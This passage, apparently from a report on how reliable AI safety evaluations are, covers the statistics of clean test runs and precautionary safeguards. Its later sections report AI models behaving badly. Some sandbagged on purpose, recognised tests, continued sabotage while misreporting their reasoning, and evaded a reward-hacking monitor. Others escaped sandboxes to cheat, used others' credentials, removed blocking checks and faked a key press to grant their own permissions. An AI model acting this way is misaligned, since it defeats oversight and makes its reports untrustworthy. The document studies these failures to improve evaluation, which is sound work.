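However, success at a test task does not prove that the model is hazardous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that evaluators cannot watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they must use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. A model might help someone pass that test without enabling them to do the laboratory work. The LessWrong post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* cites pipetting, which often takes months to learn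 from experienced scientists, although one reader replied that this is "a very thin line of defense". An evaluation can therefore have a specificity of only 90% for the hazard even if its graders never wrongly record a success.

The same gap can make failure more informative. If the substitute task is much easier than the real one, a model that fails it is unlikely to manage the real one. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that failed capability tests can be strong evidence when developers show a large margin of safety, and gives GPT-2, an early model, as an example of one unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Failure can therefore be good evidence even though evaluations cannot give a certain upper bound on what a model can do. But the margin shrinks as models improve. According to *Safety Cases*, systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

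For misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, according to Barnett and Thiergart. Evaluators may have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Being better than human attackers offers no reassurance about a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model could use abilities that no evaluator had found.

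### The rule of three

Evaluators often run many trials and observe no harmful result. Surgeons are in the same position when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication. For them, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates the rule that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

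The rule gives the highest true rate, r, at which a clean run would not be surprising. The probability of no events in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, contains 520 prompts. For that many trials, the upper limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who made 174 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean run of 520 prompts therefore gives little assurance that a model would withstand a persistent attacker.

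The strength of a clean result also depends on how well the test detects harm, not just on the number of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If an automatic grader recognises only half of a model's harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers doubles to about 6/n.

The 0.57% limit is for the rate of harmful answers, not the probability that the model is hazardous, so a developer cannot compare it with a treatment threshold of 1% and conclude that the model is safe enough. Combining several such limits in a decision also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If an attack has three steps and a model has failed all 100 trials of each, multiplying the three 3% limits gives a much more cautious figure than a 95% limit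 for the whole attack. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means stating a prior and using the full range of plausible rates.

### How much a clean result should change the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, connects clean results to the release decision. It compares two hypotheses about the share of trials in which a model produces harmful output. Under one, the model is unsafe and the rate is u. Under the other, it is acceptable and the rate is a lower value, a. The likelihood ratio of a clean result in n independent trials is:

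likelihood ratio = [(1 − u) / (1 − a)]^n

As with a negative scan, the odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Release is justified if the resulting odds are no higher than one divided by the loss ratio. The clean result must therefore have a likelihood ratio no higher than:

required ratio = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

This is the treatment threshold in another form. Solving for n gives the number of trials:

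n ≥ ln(required ratio) / ln[(1 − u) / (1 − a)]

In Kaur's main example, a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, so the required ratio is 0.01. The acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate. The regulator then needs a clean run of 915 trials if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur considers 915 trials well within reach of current practice and 92,097 out of reach.

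These figures depend heavily on the choice of acceptable rate. With 520 clean trials and an unsafe rate of 0.001, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 if the acceptable rate is 0.0005, but about 0.59 if it is zero. Setting the acceptable rate to zero halves the number of trials needed, and a lower prior reduces it further. The figures below all use a loss ratio of 100.

| Unsafe rate | Even odds, compared with half the rate | Even odds, compared with zero | 10% prior, compared with zero |
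|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 | 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 | 2,407 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 | 24,079 |

A rate of zero is the natural comparison for a capability that a model either has or lacks. Half the rate makes more sense for behaviour that every model sometimes shows, such as giving offensive answers. But the loss ratio is then hard to interpret, because the formula counts the harm done at half the rate as zero, when it would presumably be about half the harm.

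The choice of question can reverse what a harmful answer shows. Suppose the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, the safer hypothesis is half that rate, and a model gives one harmful answer in 520 trials. On average, a model at the unsafe rate would give about five harmful answers and a model at half that rate between two and three, so a single one is evidence for the safer hypothesis. If the question is whether the model can produce such an answer at all, the same result shows that it can. Kaur recognises this and treats a reproduced failure as evidence about a separate question, which no clean result can answer.

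The formula also assumes one known unsafe rate. Suppose a hazardous model is equally likely to have a rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A clean run of 520 trials almost rules out the higher rate but is only weak evidence against the lower one, so the likelihood ratio for a hazardous model against one with a rate of zero is 0.48. A developer who used the average rate, about 1 in 200, would calculate 0.07 and greatly overestimate how reassuring the run is.

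In the invented example, 520 clean trials at an unsafe rate of 0.001 reduce the model's estimated risk from 10% to 7.9% or 6.2%, depending on the comparison. Either risk is high enough to justify the safeguard at a loss ratio of 20 or 100.

Skilled testers can get more evidence from far fewer trials. In a red-team campaign, experts try to make a model misbehave and adapt their methods as they go. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide the same evidence if unsafe models misbehave at a rate of 0.001 per trial and acceptable ones at half that rate. A failed campaign would reduce the 10% risk to 1.2%, still just above the 1.0% threshold.

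If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure is weak evidence that a model is acceptable, with a likelihood ratio of only 0.67. Reports of an attack's success rate against unsafe models are therefore incomplete without its success rate against acceptable ones. Evaluators must also count a campaign as a single trial, because 100 prompts are not independent trials when an expert chooses each one in light of the last.

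### Showing that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats this question as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators choose a safety threshold for the model's success rate at a dangerous task and conclude that the true rate is lower only if the observed results would be unlikely at the threshold rate.

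At the usual 5% standard, 299 trials without a success are enough to conclude that a model's success rate is below 1%. If the model succeeds once, the evaluators need 473 trials in total. A clean run of 100 trials cannot support the conclusion, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 100 trials 37% of the time. Even 299 trials may be too few in practice, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in 26% of such evaluations, and evaluators who insisted on a clean run would then fail to clear it.

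Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them. They also propose sequential testing, in which evaluators update the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough in either direction. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. A 40% reduction would still leave about 55,000 of the 92,097 trials in Kaur's hardest case.

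Testing for many capabilities requires more trials for each. If evaluators checked ten capabilities at the 5% standard, and all ten were exactly at the threshold, they would have about a 40% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections the paper derives, divides the 5% by ten. Each capability then needs a clean run of 528 trials instead of 299.

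A hypothesis test alone cannot settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't account for how likely the model was to be hazardous before testing or how harmful each wrong decision would be. Suppose a hazardous model would complete a dangerous task in 1% of trials and a safe model never would. After 299 trials in which the model never completes the task, the probability that it is hazardous is 0.5% if it was 10% before testing, and 4.7% if it was 50%. If omitting a needed safeguard is 100 times as harmful as adding an unnecessary one, the developer can omit the safeguard in the first case but should add it in the second, even though the test results are the same.

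### Testing one model after another

Developers release new models regularly, so they also need to know how soon their tests would reveal that a capability had become dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing danger on a single scale. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects, which is a lower bound. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate along the scale, then:

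chance of missing a crossing = e^−(detection rate × distance past the threshold)

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a detection rate of 0.5 per level, the chance that the tests miss the crossing by the time a model reaches level 10 is e^−2.5, or about 8%. If evaluators have few tests for danger above level 6, so that the rate there drops to 0.1, the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance is over 80%. Bova and colleagues chose the numbers only as illustrations, but the example shows why tests that work well on today's models can give false reassurance about later ones.

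Repeating the old tests does not fix this because, in the model, an unchanged test gives the same result on each new system. Only tests for levels the system has newly reached add information. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe danger. They also warn that competition can leave too little time to build the harder tests.

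The model assumes that tests never give false positives, and its detection rates are hard to estimate. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems, and concluded that they could not readily convert the results into detection rates. The model is therefore useful for planning tests, but developers cannot yet use it to calculate the remaining risk of a particular release.

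### Where the medical comparison fails

Hope and colleagues could measure the sensitivity of PSMA PET because 75 men in their trial had cancer in their pelvic nodes. Developers have no comparable group of models known to have a particular dangerous capability. Running 520 prompts on one model is like taking 520 blood samples from one patient. The results help to show how often that model gives harmful answers to those prompts, but not how often the evaluation detects hazardous models. The 10% prior in the example is also a judgement about a new model, because there is no large group of similar models in which to count the hazardous ones.

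As a partial remedy, Kaur recommends running the evaluation on a reference model known to have the capability. Such positive controls can be used to estimate sensitivity, but a developer would need many of them. To be 95% confident that sensitivity exceeds the 92% required in the invented example, a developer would have to test 36 independent controls and detect the capability in all of them. A developer who needed only the average estimate to exceed 92%, and who began by considering every sensitivity equally likely, would need 11 detections out of 11. Versions of a single model trained in the same way would not count as independent controls.

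The controls must also resemble the model under test. A capability may be easier to detect in a model trained to display it openly than in one that acquired it by chance, just as large deposits of cancer are easier to see than small ones.

Evaluations also lack a reference standard, such as the examination of removed tissue in medicine. Some misses are discovered after release. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until the system was public. But if no one reports a problem, the model may be safe, or no one may have looked in the right place. Counting only the misses that become public would make evaluations seem more sensitive than they are.

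*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument relied on the model's poor results in tests of stealth and situational awareness (its understanding of its own circumstances). The reviewers judged that these results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

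Test prompts may also differ from the requests a model receives after release. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A harm rate measured on such prompts therefore cannot be assumed to hold in deployment. The sets may still test deliberate attacks well, since the queries they were compared with came from ordinary use.

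The formulas assume independent trials, but evaluators often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (prompts per template − 1) × correlation

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit from the rule of three therefore rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

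Correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has many variants of the same questions. Its average correlation was about 0.9, so the whole test was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Sampling several answers to the same prompt raises a similar problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that 256 attempts per problem can be equivalent to only about two independent observations for estimating an average score. Repeated sampling is more useful for finding a single success, but the chance of finding one is still lower than it would be if the attempts were independent.

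Unlike a tumour being scanned, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model might deliberately fail an evaluation to hide a dangerous ability. Models can also interfere with a test. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and obtained information that helped them cheat.

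Extra trials cannot detect a model that recognises a test and hides its ability throughout. If 20% of hazardous models would do this and the evaluation caught all the others, its sensitivity would be 80%, whether it used 500 prompts or 500,000. In the invented example, the required sensitivity of 92% would be unattainable if more than about 8% of hazardous models hid their ability. A positive control that does not hide its ability would not reveal this weakness.

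### Whether rough numbers are better than none

These problems might suggest that developers should not use the formulas at all. Barrett and colleagues considered giving numerical likelihood ratios for the evidence they reviewed but decided against it because the estimates would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who worked through the exercise found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles but did not find its outputs directly useful.

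A release decision depends on the same assumptions whether or not anyone states them. A developer who omits a safeguard because a model passed is acting as if the remaining risk were below the treatment threshold. In the invented example, with a loss ratio of 100, omitting the safeguard is reasonable only if the evaluation catches at least 92% of hazardous models. Once the developer states that assumed detection rate, outsiders can ask for evidence. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should be required to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Kaur proposes that developers publish the number and type of trials, the correlation between them, the results on a positive control, and the prior and loss ratio behind the decision.

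Stating the assumptions also makes it easier to combine different kinds of evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain quantities by probabilities. A network for phishing, for example, could combine test results with information about attackers and defences, and researchers could update it as new evidence arrived.

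Barrett and colleagues' objection is strongest against a single precise figure. A range avoids false precision and can still settle a decision. Suppose experts agree that the evaluation's specificity is 90%, but disagree about whether the prior is 5% or 20% and whether the sensitivity is 50% or 80%. The remaining risk after a pass is then between 1.2% and 12%. At a loss ratio of 100, the threshold is 1.0%, so even the most optimistic expert should favour the safeguard. At a ratio of 20, the threshold of 4.8% falls inside the range, so better evidence about the prior or the sensitivity could change the decision.

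## How much AI safety evaluations miss

Developers could narrow such ranges by running their evaluations on models known to be hazardous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this on a small scale, and its results come closest to measuring a safety evaluation's sensitivity. Most other evidence shows that evaluations do or could miss hazards, but not how often.

### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

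Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for behaviour such as deception, hidden goals and attempts to undermine safeguards. To test these audits, Anthropic's researchers deliberately made models misbehave and checked whether an audit would detect this. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results.

| What the researchers planted | Who audited | Found |
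|---|---|---|
| A well-disguised fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 | People | 1 of 1 |
| Odd behaviours that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was instructed to show | Automated audit | 7 of 10 |
| Subtle misalignment in variants of Claude Sonnet 4 | Automated audit and a brief human review | 4 of 4 |
| Undisguised hostility to Anthropic in variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A person with an automated agent | 3 of 3 |
| Faulty code, written only after repeated use with the same memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | 0 of 1 |

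Together, the audits found 15 of 19 planted problems, or 79%. If these were 19 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 94%. In the hypothetical release decision, the developer needed a sensitivity of about 60% at a loss ratio of 20 and 92% at a ratio of 100. Both values lie inside the interval, so these results can't show whether the audits were sensitive enough at either ratio. The uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests, because several of the models were variants of one another and the auditing methods differed.

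The planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones. Only the Haiku model had a fault that researchers had worked hard to disguise. The model that escaped detection had not been trained to hide its behaviour, but the behaviour appeared only in unusual conditions. Anthropic concludes that its audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never appears in either the audit or the company's own use of a model. It adds that its separate monitoring system did detect the faulty code.

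The exercises provide less evidence about specificity. The person auditing the Sonnet 4.5 variants correctly cleared two harmless models. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, however, the human reviewers found concerning behaviour in all four of the ordinary models used for comparison, though less than in the misaligned variants. Anthropic attributes this to how it had trained the ordinary models. The automated audit rated each misaligned variant as worse than its ordinary counterpart, but a developer testing a new model has no harmless copy to compare it with.

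Anthropic also measured the sensitivity of a monitor that looks for reward hacking during training, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of a set of known hacks often enough for Anthropic to treat them as severe. Researchers then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught. All of them still counted as severe after one rewrite, but with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model brought about 40% of them below that level.

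The monitor's sensitivity to these hacks fell to about 60% when a model had many chances to evade it. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models to get past the monitor. But the result shows that sensitivity measured on undisguised behaviour may not hold for a model that is trying to hide what it is doing.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. The GPT-4 Turbo example showed how much a score can change with better scaffolding, and more recent results suggest that several smaller weaknesses in elicitation can add up.

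*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how test conditions affect scores, using published results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix faults in real software. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and compares scores under progressively worse conditions. Moving to weaker scaffolding reduces the score to 53% of the previous one, and moving to fewer tools reduces it to 69% of the previous one. The model also changes in both comparisons, so these figures probably overstate the effect of elicitation alone.

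Small losses can compound. If an evaluation is weak in nine ways and each lowers a model's performance by 5%, the model will show only 63% of its ability. If each lowers performance by 10%, the model will show 39%. This assumes that the losses are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge is a simplification, since strength in one part of a test can make up for weakness in another.

Changing the prompt can change an evaluation's result. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length. When researchers told it to attempt only tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed, it attempted a single task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate in a second test, so the improvement may have been a coincidence.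 Either way, evaluators who used only one prompt on one test could have reached quite different conclusions about the model, depending on which they chose.

Further training can also bring out hidden ability. Anthropic ran SHADE-Arena on a version of Mythos Preview that it had trained to refuse fewer harmful requests. This version was no better at acting secretly, so refusals were probably not hiding much ability. Anthropic did not train the model on the secret tasks themselves, so it could not rule out a false negative caused by deliberate underperformance. It worried that simple versions of such training would teach the model to evade the monitor better than it otherwise could, which could produce a false alarm.

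Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, acknowledges that evaluators have no clear point at which to stop trying new prompts. If one prompt raises a model's score, another might raise it further, and even after ten prompts make no difference, an eleventh could. Comparisons between weak and strong elicitation therefore show how much the weak method missed, but they don't measure what the strong one missed, so the sensitivity of the best available evaluation remains unknown.

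### Academic tests of outdated models

Published research can mislead in a simpler way, by testing models that are already out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated a language model. They compared the models in these papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

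The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best, which is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Among the 746 papers that stated when they had tested a model with a known score, the gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may use newer models, or the estimated dates for the other papers may exaggerate the delay.

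Many papers also omit information that readers need to judge how well the tests drew out a model's abilities. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% reported in their full text whether reasoning was turned on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A reader could easily take an old model's failure, in a test without tools, as evidence that current models lack the ability.

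Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models or methods, so they do not know how many of the negative findings would change. The papers they audited cover fields such as medicine, law and education, and few are likely to be dangerous capability evaluations. The audit shows that the literature is a poor source of reassurance about the latest models, but it does not measure the sensitivity of developers' own tests.

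### A laboratory trial with few successes

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. Such trials come closer to the real hazard than written questions do. In the trial, 4 of the 77 participants with AI help (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

The trial had too few successes to rule out meaningful uplift, the increase in people's success that comes from using AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from roughly 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, which would be double the rate without AI.

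A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, the equivalent of a test's sensitivity. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The result is still some evidence against a doubling. These counts are about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the completion rate. Someone who had thought a doubling was 30% likely, with no effect as the only alternative, should lower that to about 14%. Whether 14% is low enough to omit a safeguard depends on the loss ratio.

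By contrast, a later statistical model estimated that AI made participants 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each task. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have moderately reduced the chance of success, had no effect or more than doubled it. Even a modest improvement could matter if someone has to complete several tasks in a row. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely.

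The trial used models from mid-2025, so even a much larger study of the same kind would not have shown what later models can do. The trial also does not show that anyone missed a dangerous capability, because nobody knows whether those models had one.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the errors described so far, those caused by evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested) occur only if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models behaved worse in tests, the opposite of what researchers have usually worried about.

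Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published the study on 3 November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

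The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model. According to the study, what they thought the test was for mattered more. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for one of those instructions and ignored it.

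The overall success rate was 46.1%. It would have been about 15 points higher if every attempt had gone as well as those in which the model guessed correctly, so wrong guesses could explain a good part of the gap between tests and real use. They may not explain all of it, because Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and the test cases may have been harder. The scenarios that led models to guess wrongly may also have been harder for other reasons.

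In this study, evaluation awareness made the models look less safe than they were. This kind of error lowers a test's specificity, because evaluators flag models that would behave acceptably in use. The study does not measure sensitivity and covers only one kind of behaviour, so it gives little reassurance that other tests, such as those for deception, err in the same direction.

Anthropic found some evidence that recognising a test made Mythos Preview look slightly safer on some measures. Its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were linked to recognising a test, then repeated several evaluations. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but its tendency to deceive people or seek power changed little. Anthropic had no direct evidence that suppressing these patterns would reveal a model that behaved well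 only when it recognised a test.

Other studies have found conditions that could lead to such misses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models 297 scenarios in which they acted as research assistants inside an AI company. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no case of a model starting to sabotage the research on its own initiative. But when asked to, every model could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use. UK AISI therefore could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they recognised the tests.

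A second part of the study gave models a history in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning did not match what it told the user 65% of the time. A clean result in one set of scenarios therefore did not extend to another. The second set was artificial, though, and a model in normal use might never encounter such a history.

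The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests, and asked the models to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools. But all the models overestimated how many transcripts came from tests, and sometimes the question itself made them suspect one. Because the models were asked, these scores don't measure how often they would notice a test unprompted.

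Evaluators cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, correctly identified tests 80% of the time, but it said that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. If the model recognised tests just as often without being asked, searching its answers for such remarks would have found only about 3% of the cases where it recognised a test. Looking inside a model may reveal more. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

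According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic later accepted in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that they could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model might do so because people had told it to, or to improve its chances of release. In research published in December 2025, testers could not reliably identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

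None of these results gives the share of hazardous models that would escape detection by recognising a test.

### What a 24-hour check missed

Some misses are found only when people start using a model. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its staff use it as an agent, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of check at the same time, including trying to get the model to steal its own weights and replaying a week of real coding requests from inside the company. The group found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

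Anthropic confirms in the model's system card, a published account of its abilities and risks, that this check missed the most concerning behaviour. That behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use inside the company. Staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one case, monitoring showed that an earlier version had started a second agent that needed permission for certain actions, and had then written a program that simulated a key press to grant it.

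The check had already found that the model sometimes misrepresented its work, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing secret tasks without a monitor noticing. Whether the overall result was a false negative depends on which hazard is meant. The check missed that the model would take reckless steps to finish a task, but later evidence has so far agreed with its result on whether the model consistently pursued goals of its own. One such miss proves that the check's sensitivity is below 100% but gives little other information about it.

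Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Its automated auditor imitated very long working sessions poorly, and the worst behaviour tended to occur in those sessions. Restricting access to a few testers kept the model contained but limited the variety of situations it was used in. The short deadline encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures.

Rarity made the problem worse, because attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses in monitored internal use. If the rate were one in 10,000, testers who looked at 1,000 ordinary responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case, and they would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance. Testers can improve their odds by creating situations that provoke the behaviour, but only if they know which situations do so.

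During training, Mythos Preview had tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, usually to find a shortcut to the answer. Anthropic says that this behaviour raised some concern but that it was unclear how it would carry over to real use. Like an intermediate grade on a scan, it was evidence of a hazard but not a clear positive.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed for long tasks. After incidents in internal use, OpenAI suspended that use and turned the failures into new evaluations. It reports that models which did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in use. This suggests that the evaluations measure real differences in safety, but tests built from known failures may not find a different kind of failure in the next model.

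Even real use reveals only some problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that when models escaped from their restricted computing environments, they did so mostly to report that they had finished a task. People learned of those escapes because the models reported them. If a model escaped for another reason and did not report it, the escape might go unnoticed.

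### Combining tests, monitoring and audits

Each method can fail, so developers use several. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

Fixed tests help compare models and detect when a new one is worse than the last, but a model may work out how OpenAI will grade it. Monitoring shows what models do in real work, but people may not use them in the unusual situations where the worst behaviour occurs. In the audits, AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records without telling the user.

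These discoveries show that audits can find serious problems. To estimate the audits' sensitivity, or the share of problems they find, OpenAI would also need to know how many they missed. Comparing two methods can help estimate that number. Suppose auditors find 20 kinds of problem and monitors find 15, with 10 on both lists. The auditors found 10 of the monitors' 15, or two-thirds. If the methods are independent, the auditors' 20 are also about two-thirds of all the problems, so there are about 30 in total. The two methods found 25 between them, so both missed about five.

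That estimate is too low if the methods tend to miss the same problems. A behaviour that appears only in very long tasks, for instance, may be hard for auditors to provoke and rare in the records that monitors see. The overlap between the two lists would then make each method seem to find more than it does. The calculation also counts every problem equally, although one missed problem may be far more dangerous than the other four.

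OpenAI is also trying to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes anonymised conversations with an earlier model and puts the new model into the same situations. This should cover ordinary requests better than invented prompts do. But if the simulated tools return inconsistent results, the model can still notice that the situation is artificial.

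According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, and that a scenario that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. If so, a developer who measured an evaluation's sensitivity on last year's models cannot assume that it is the same for newer ones.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a plan for the research organisation's staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Their findings would be most useful for release decisions if they included how many known cases the evaluations missed and how hard those cases were to find.

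## Precautionary safeguards adopted by AI developers

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly added safeguards to new models without having established that the models were dangerous. Their evaluations were usually inconclusive. The models' performance on substitute tasks worried the companies but didn't prove that the models could help someone cause a disaster.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework that sets out which protections a model needs as its abilities grow. In May 2025, the policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required ASL-3 if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below this threshold,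 so an inconclusive evaluation led to stricter protection by default.

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4 was inconclusive, and the company could not rule out that the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks used as proxies for weapons-related work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic evaluated at about the same time, improved only modestly and did not approach the ASL-3 threshold.

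Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that scan prompts and answers as they appear and block information useful for making biological weapons. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It described the extra computation as moderate, expected the filters to block some legitimate questions, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted.

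Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. Nine months later it was still using and improving them, at what it called reasonable cost. In April 2026 it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed the same threshold. The absence of a biological attack since then does not settle whether the safeguards were needed, because there might have been no attack without them either.

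### ChatGPT agent

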